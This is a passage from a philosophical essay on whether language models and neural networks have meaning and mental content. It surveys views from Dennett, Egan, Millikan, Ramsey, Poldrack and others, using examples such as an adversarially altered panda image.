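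Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that language models lack even this, partly because a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true only at the first step, because a transformer then adjusts each word's vector based on the words around it. They also argue that a model could at most intend to predict tokens, since that is what it is trained to do. But a training objective doesn't determine what a model's states are about. A model can have a state that is about the animal and leads it to write "bat" only if its states can have content, so the argument can't be more certain than the answer to whether they can.

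Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that meaning requires intentions is also doubtful. A railway station's computer can assemble the announcement "The 9.42 to York is 12 minutes late" from recordings, though no one intended to say this about that train. Passengers understand the announcement, and it can be false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that engineers meant the recordings to have their usual meanings. But a company that deploys a chatbot to answer questions in English has a similar intention for the chatbot's words.

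### Meaning from a shared language

Grindrod doubts that training gives a model's internal states functions directed at the world. But he uses two theories to argue that the model's outputs can still be meaningful, because words get their meaning from a language that people share.

According to Gareth Evans, each name belongs to a practice, which includes the information a community associates with the name. The people who met Aristotle were "producers" in the practice for his name, because they could add information from their dealings with him. Everyone today is a "consumer", who refers to Aristotle using information others have passed on. Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of every name they use, which is an attractive way of saying that their words have meaning but depend on us for it. However, Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in a particular practice,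 and Grindrod drops that requirement.

Ruth Millikan holds that people keep using a word because doing so benefits both speakers and hearers, and that this history gives the word its meaning, whatever is in a speaker's mind on a given occasion. If an ant's trail in the sand happens to spell "boot", the ant hasn't used the word, because the word's history had nothing to do with the trail. A language model, however, writes "boot" because of how people have used the word.

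Grindrod wants to exclude very simple programs, such as one that chooses each word based only on the previous word. He says such a program captures too little of why people use the words they do. But programs differ only in degree in how much of this they capture, and it seems more natural to say that the simple program produces meaningful words in a poor order.

If a machine has no intentions, something else has to settle what its ambiguous words mean, and often the rest of the text does. For example, a chatbot asked whether any mammals can fly may reply that a bat is a mammal and can fly. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that "bat" has no meaning even here, and that a reader who takes it to mean the animal is pretending that a competent speaker wrote the reply. They call the result "ersatz" meaning. But the words around "bat" rule out the other reading, so it is hard to see what an intention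 would add. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", however, "she" could be either woman. If a model produced those sentences with no other context, there might be no fact about who wore the glasses. That output would then be indeterminate, but the model's other outputs could still have meaning.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argue that a language model's output can have meaning derived from people. They compare the model to a photocopier, which has no intentions but makes meaningful copies of a book. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the copier preserves the meaning of the original, while a model responds only to statistical patterns. If English words had meant something different but people had written the same texts, the model would have learned the same weights. But the photocopier would also have produced the same pages, so by this test it is no more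 sensitive to meaning than the model.

### Theories that fit more than humans

Cappelen and Dever think that such disputes arise partly because philosophers developed their theories of meaning by studying humans. Theories that trace content to what helped an animal's ancestors survive, for example, don't directly apply to AI systems. Cappelen and Dever recommend keeping the general idea that content depends on a system's surroundings and history, and removing the details that apply only to humans. They warn against removing too much, because a theory that required only some relation to the environment would be almost uninformative.

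In Cappelen and Dever's account of names, a system can use a name to refer to whatever was the main source of the information it received about that name in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the main source of what a model has learned about the name, the model would be referring to the boxer even when it tells a different Muhammad his credit score. This is a good objection to relying on training alone, but Cappelen and Dever could meet it by also counting the information that the model receives from the customer during the conversation.

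It is still hard to tell which features are peculiar to humans. Intentions may be essential to meaning, or they may only be the usual way people connect their words to a shared language. Cappelen and Dever suggest choosing the theory that lets interpreters gain the most knowledge from a system's outputs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye similarly advise readers to choose the interpretation of an output that is likely to teach them most. They think choosing this way makes a pretence useful, whereas Cappelen and Dever think their approach helps to show what the output really means.

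## Is content a fact about machines or a useful description of them?

If interpreters can choose a theory of meaning based on what it lets them learn from a machine's words, perhaps they can choose a theory of content for the machine's internal states in the same way. The criteria for content would then be ways of describing machines, each better for some purposes than for others, rather than rival attempts to discover a fact. Realists about content disagree, because they think that whether a state represents something doesn't depend on whether it is useful to say so.

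### Content as successful interpretation

Someone playing against a chess computer could try to predict its next move from its circuits or program. It is usually much easier to assume the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and then look for its best move. Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. In his view, a system has beliefs if this strategy reliably predicts its behaviour, and its beliefs have whatever content the best interpretation assigns. He didn't regard content as a fiction, because a successful interpretation picks out a real pattern that a list of circuit states wouldn't show.

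Dennett denied that there is always a deeper fact behind the interpretation. In 1987 he described an American drinks machine that enters a certain state when someone inserts a quarter. A Panamanian quarter-balboa, which is physically almost identical, triggers the same state. In the United States, accepting the balboa is an error. If the owner moves the machine to Panama to collect balboas, accepting a quarter becomes the error. Dennett thought nothing further settles what the state really means, and that the same is true of animals, except that natural selection takes the place of the owner.

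Realists reply that the predictions must succeed for a reason. One chess program might compute its moves using a state for each piece, while another might look up the same moves in an enormous table. The same interpretation would fit both, but only the first seems to have states that represent individual pieces. Dennett could answer that nobody could build such a table. That is probably true, but it doesn't explain what inside a real machine makes the interpretation work.

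The intentional stance applies to whole systems, so we can't use it directly to decide whether one pattern of activations is about depth. Sprevak and Fallon report a suggestion by Nick Shea that might bring realists and Dennett's followers closer. Realists usually attribute representations one at a time. Shea argues that an agent's representations have to be coherent in some sense, so realists should perhaps attribute them together, as Dennett's followers do. This could matter for a robot, but probably not for an image classifier, which is hardly an agent.

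### Content as a gloss on a computation

Egan (2013), in *How to think about mental content*, looks at what a computational theory needs in order to explain a capacity. One of her examples is a model of reaching in which the brain subtracts the hand's position from the target's. If the camper's hand is at (10, 20) and her cup is at (40, 60), in centimetres, the difference is (30, 40), so her hand has 50 cm to go. Her brain turns this difference into changes in her joint angles, and keeps updating the difference until it reaches zero. A mariner who knows where his ship and a buried treasure lie relative to his home port can find his course by the same subtraction, because nothing in it concerns cups or treasure.

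Egan calls the numbers and vectors in such a theory "mathematical content". The location of the cup is "cognitive content", and she thinks the theory is complete without it. Egan explains in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* that a full theory also describes the system's normal environment, including the things that correlate with its internal states. These facts explain why the subtraction brings the camper's hand to the cup. Saying that a state represents the cup's location adds a gloss, an informal description that connects the theory with our ordinary talk of knowing where things are. Egan holds that states have accuracy conditions only relative to a gloss, so we need one to call some runs of the process accurate and others mistaken.

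On Egan's view, different purposes justify different glosses. Flies, food and small dark moving things all correlate with the state that makes a frog snap. Egan would let a theorist call the state "fly" to explain the frog's place in its environment, "food" to explain its survival, and "small dark moving thing" to explain how the mechanism works. If she is right, Millikan and Neander can assign different contents to the frog's state without disagreeing.

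Orlandi (2026) replies in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* that our inability to say exactly what the frog's state represents doesn't show that it represents nothing, or that the answer depends only on our interests. Egan also argues that a state's content isn't essential to it, since the same kind of state could mean something else in another system. Orlandi responds that a barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, so what it measures depends on where someone installs it, but it still measures something.

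Realists also ask why the computational description fits the system so well. Egan can point to the correlations in the environment, but a realist such as Shea thinks that such a correlation gives a state its content if the system exploits it. The two sides then agree about most of the facts but disagree about whether those facts favour one content over the others, and whether they make the state accurate or inaccurate without anyone's gloss.

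Another objection is that the computation itself may depend on how we interpret the device. Suppose a device gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. It computes "and" if "high" stands for 1 and "low" for 0, but "or" if the assignment is reversed. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir points out that if cognitive content helps to determine which computation a system performs, and that content is a gloss, then the computation is partly a gloss too. Egan denies that computational theories rely on cognitive content in this way. She can also say that the device's causal organisation is the same under both descriptions. That is a good reply, but it makes the explanation depend more on causes and less on mathematics.

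### Ramsey's job description

William Ramsey asks what a state must do to count as a representation, which he calls the "job description" challenge. Serving as a representation has to be part of the explanation of what the state does. Responding reliably to something and passing the effect on is not enough. Cells in the pancreas, for example, respond to blood sugar as receptors, or causal relays, but few philosophers would say that they represent it as the brain represents what we think about.

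In *The physics of representation*, Poldrack (2020) argues that states of object-recognition networks meet the challenge. They respond to features of the scene, as receptors do, but their organisation also reflects how objects consist of parts, and parts of simpler features. He adds that neural representations can function when the thing represented is absent. For instance, stimulating the right cells in a mouse's visual cortex makes the mouse behave as if it had seen something. The networks' states can also misrepresent.

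Poldrack's most original argument is that nothing could behave intelligently without representations. Two pixels, each with 256 levels of grey, have 65,536 possible combinations. A photograph of his cat wearing a hat has about 1.5 million pixels, so the number of possible pictures of that size is 256 multiplied by itself about 1.5 million times. No system could memorise an answer for each. Yet in 2019 an image-recognition tool gave a probability of 99.5 per cent that the picture showed a cat, although it had almost certainly never encountered a cat in a hat. It could do this only because its organisation suits the pictures that the physical world produces, in which, for instance, an object stays the same when its image shifts slightly.

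This is a convincing argument against memorisation, but it doesn't show that any particular state is about something. A network could operate on the principle that objects survive small shifts without representing anything. Ramsey himself still wants more evidence. Sprevak and Fallon report that he and John Krakauer think neuroscientists could often explain and predict just as much by calling a state a "causal mediator". Ramsey and Krakauer would look at how higher-level operations use the state before calling it a representation.

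### One network state described twice

Poldrack's example of misrepresentation is a picture of a panda that a network classifies as a gibbon after someone has altered it too slightly for people to notice. To see how this can happen, suppose a simplified unit multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, then adds up the results. If the total is above 1, the network outputs "gibbon". The original panda gives −0.5. Someone then changes every pixel by 0.02, making it brighter where the weight is positive and darker where it is negative. Each change adds only 0.0002 to the total, but together they add 2. The total is now 1.5, so the network outputs "gibbon".

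That description treats the unit as a causal relay, and it completely explains the output. We can also say that the unit represents a gibbon and that the altered panda makes it misrepresent. This second description doesn't help explain why the total rose, but it adds that the result is an error, which isn't part of the arithmetic.

The second description is more useful for explaining success. Suppose the unit's total is above 1 for 950 of 1,000 new photographs of gibbons, taken from many angles and in different light, and hardly ever for other animals. The relay description consists of 1,000 separate sums and leaves out gibbons, so we can't learn from it what the 950 photographs have in common. Egan would say we can just add that the unit's activity correlates with gibbons. She is right that this explains the success without the word "represents", but the word adds that the other 50 cases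 are failures, and that the unit was supposed to respond to gibbons rather than to whatever raises its total.

Poldrack thinks training settles this. Developers trained the network to reduce errors in classifying objects, so the content can't be "gibbon or altered panda". This argument works for the label, which is what the training scored, but less well for units in earlier layers, which might correctly represent a texture that the altered picture does contain.

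Describing a state in terms of its content also adds more when the system uses that state in several ways. In the classifier, the unit leads only to a label, so calling it a relay leaves out little. But suppose a zoo's robot used the same unit to choose an animal's food, select its enclosure and record its species. The hypothesis that the robot has mistaken a panda for a gibbon would then predict errors in all three tasks. A complete causal account would also predict these errors, but it would not give a simple reason why they occur together.

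### Three ways of using the word "representation"

Part of the dispute arises because different fields use "representation" differently. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the term and sorts the uses into three levels.

| Level | A state represents something if it ... | Typical evidence | What counts as misrepresentation |
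|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Information | depends on it statistically | A correlation | Nothing |
| 2: Usable | carries information that is relevant to a goal, in a format that other processes could use, or both | A simple probe can read the information | The state fails to serve the task that researchers have in mind |
| 3: Used | affects later processing or behaviour | An intervention changes what the system does | The state leads the system to act wrongly |

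Computer scientists often work at level 1, philosophers more often require level 3, and all three levels are common in neuroscience. At a 2024 conference, Baker and colleagues informally asked visitors to their poster which level they used in their thinking and which in their publications. Some used a higher level in their thinking than in their publications, but none used a lower one.

One of their examples shows why the choice matters. Someone puts on glasses that flip the image entering her eyes, and reaches to the left for an object on her right. Her visual states carry as much information about the object as anyone else's, so at level 1 she hasn't misrepresented it. At level 3 we can look at how her brain uses that information and trace the error to the way a visual state guides her arm.

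Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels, since each suits different research. They conclude that the question of what "really" is a representation loses much of its force in neuroscience, because a state can be a representation in many ways. A realist can accept all three levels and reply that "representation" may name several real properties. Researchers don't decide whether later layers use a state, and Baker and colleagues agree that we can ask whether a brain really has the structure a theory attributes to it.

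Goals are harder for the realist to explain. Information about the texture of a maze's walls is irrelevant to a rat if its task is to get through the maze, but relevant if its task is to find food and it could climb out. Unless the rat's history or needs determine its task, someone has to specify it. On a teleosemantic account, a network's task would be determined by its training.

### When does a new kind of system first have content?

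Suppose a network with random weights represents nothing, and after training it represents depth. A realist should be able to say what changed. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* argues that five major frameworks, including teleosemantics, can't explain such a change because they start with a system already organised to use content. The paper compares this to using genetic replication to explain how the first replicator appeared.

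The paper accepts that natural selection doesn't presuppose content. It objects that teleosemantics applies only if other parts of the system already use the selected state to guide behaviour in the right way, and it regards this use as representational. Explaining how that earlier organisation arose would raise the same problem again. To avoid the regress, a theory would have to describe the earlier system without attributing content to it and still make the change intelligible.

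The paper calls Burge an ally rather than one of its main targets, because he treats the origin of representation as a real problem. But it notes that objectification, as he describes it, begins with sensory systems that can already form perceptual states of the right kind. His account therefore doesn't explain how a system that represents nothing comes to represent something.

A teleosemanticist can reply that the first use of a state may be purely causal. In an early animal, a light-sensitive cell might have happened to be connected to a muscle, so that a shadow made the animal dart away. The cell represented nothing at first, but animals with this connection escaped more predators, and their descendants inherited it for that reason. The cell now has a function, which it fails to perform when a passing cloud sets it off. Training could give a function to an initially random connection in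 the same way. There may be no exact generation or training step at which content begins, but that doesn't create a regress.

The paper could answer that the animal's cell still has no content, because the paper holds that a system has content only if its own organisation recognises failures. Many teleosemanticists would reject that requirement, which resembles Adams and Maher's demand for self-correction. The disagreement is then about what content is, and the charge of presupposing content is much weaker.

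Burge could instead reply that his explanatory test could show that a trained network represents depth even if nobody can explain how it came to do so. Similarly, a doctor can establish that a patient has an infection without knowing how she caught it. But the test is hard to apply to a new kind of system, because scientists may not yet know the best explanation of its behaviour.

### Agreeing on every experiment

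Two theorists could agree on every experiment and still disagree about content. Suppose they accept that one of VGGT's internal states corresponds to depth, that changing it changes the output as expected, and that training preserved it for this reason. One might still say that the state represents depth, while the other says that this is only a convenient description. Another experiment on VGGT wouldn't settle this, because they would agree about its result too. *Editors' introduction* (Artiga and Martínez, 2025) reports a similar argument by Zoe Drayson, in reply to philosophers who think scientists can prove that representations exist by manipulating them. She argues that whether a scientist has manipulated a representation, and not just a state, depends on theoretical assumptions.

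Some of these disagreements are about words. If one theorist means level 1 and the other means level 3, they can resolve the disagreement by saying so. Others are about explanation, such as whether correlations are enough to explain VGGT's success or whether we also need the idea of accuracy. Experiments can make one answer more plausible, for example by showing that a single hypothesis about content predicts many different errors, but they don't settle these questions by themselves.

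The remaining disagreement is about what makes a state accurate or inaccurate. Suppose a robot on Mars misjudges the distance to a rock long after everyone who knew about the robot has died. A realist says that its state is inaccurate, and Egan can agree, because we supply a gloss when we describe the case. They disagree about whether the state would be inaccurate without any gloss, a question engineers could leave open and still repair the robot.

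The answer matters more to someone who wants to contrast machines with animals. Egan's arguments apply to the camper's visual system as much as to a network, so they can't show that the camper has real content and the network doesn't. Anyone who says that content is a fact about animals but merely a way of talking about machines has to find a relevant difference between the two, such as that animals have biological functions or standards of their own.
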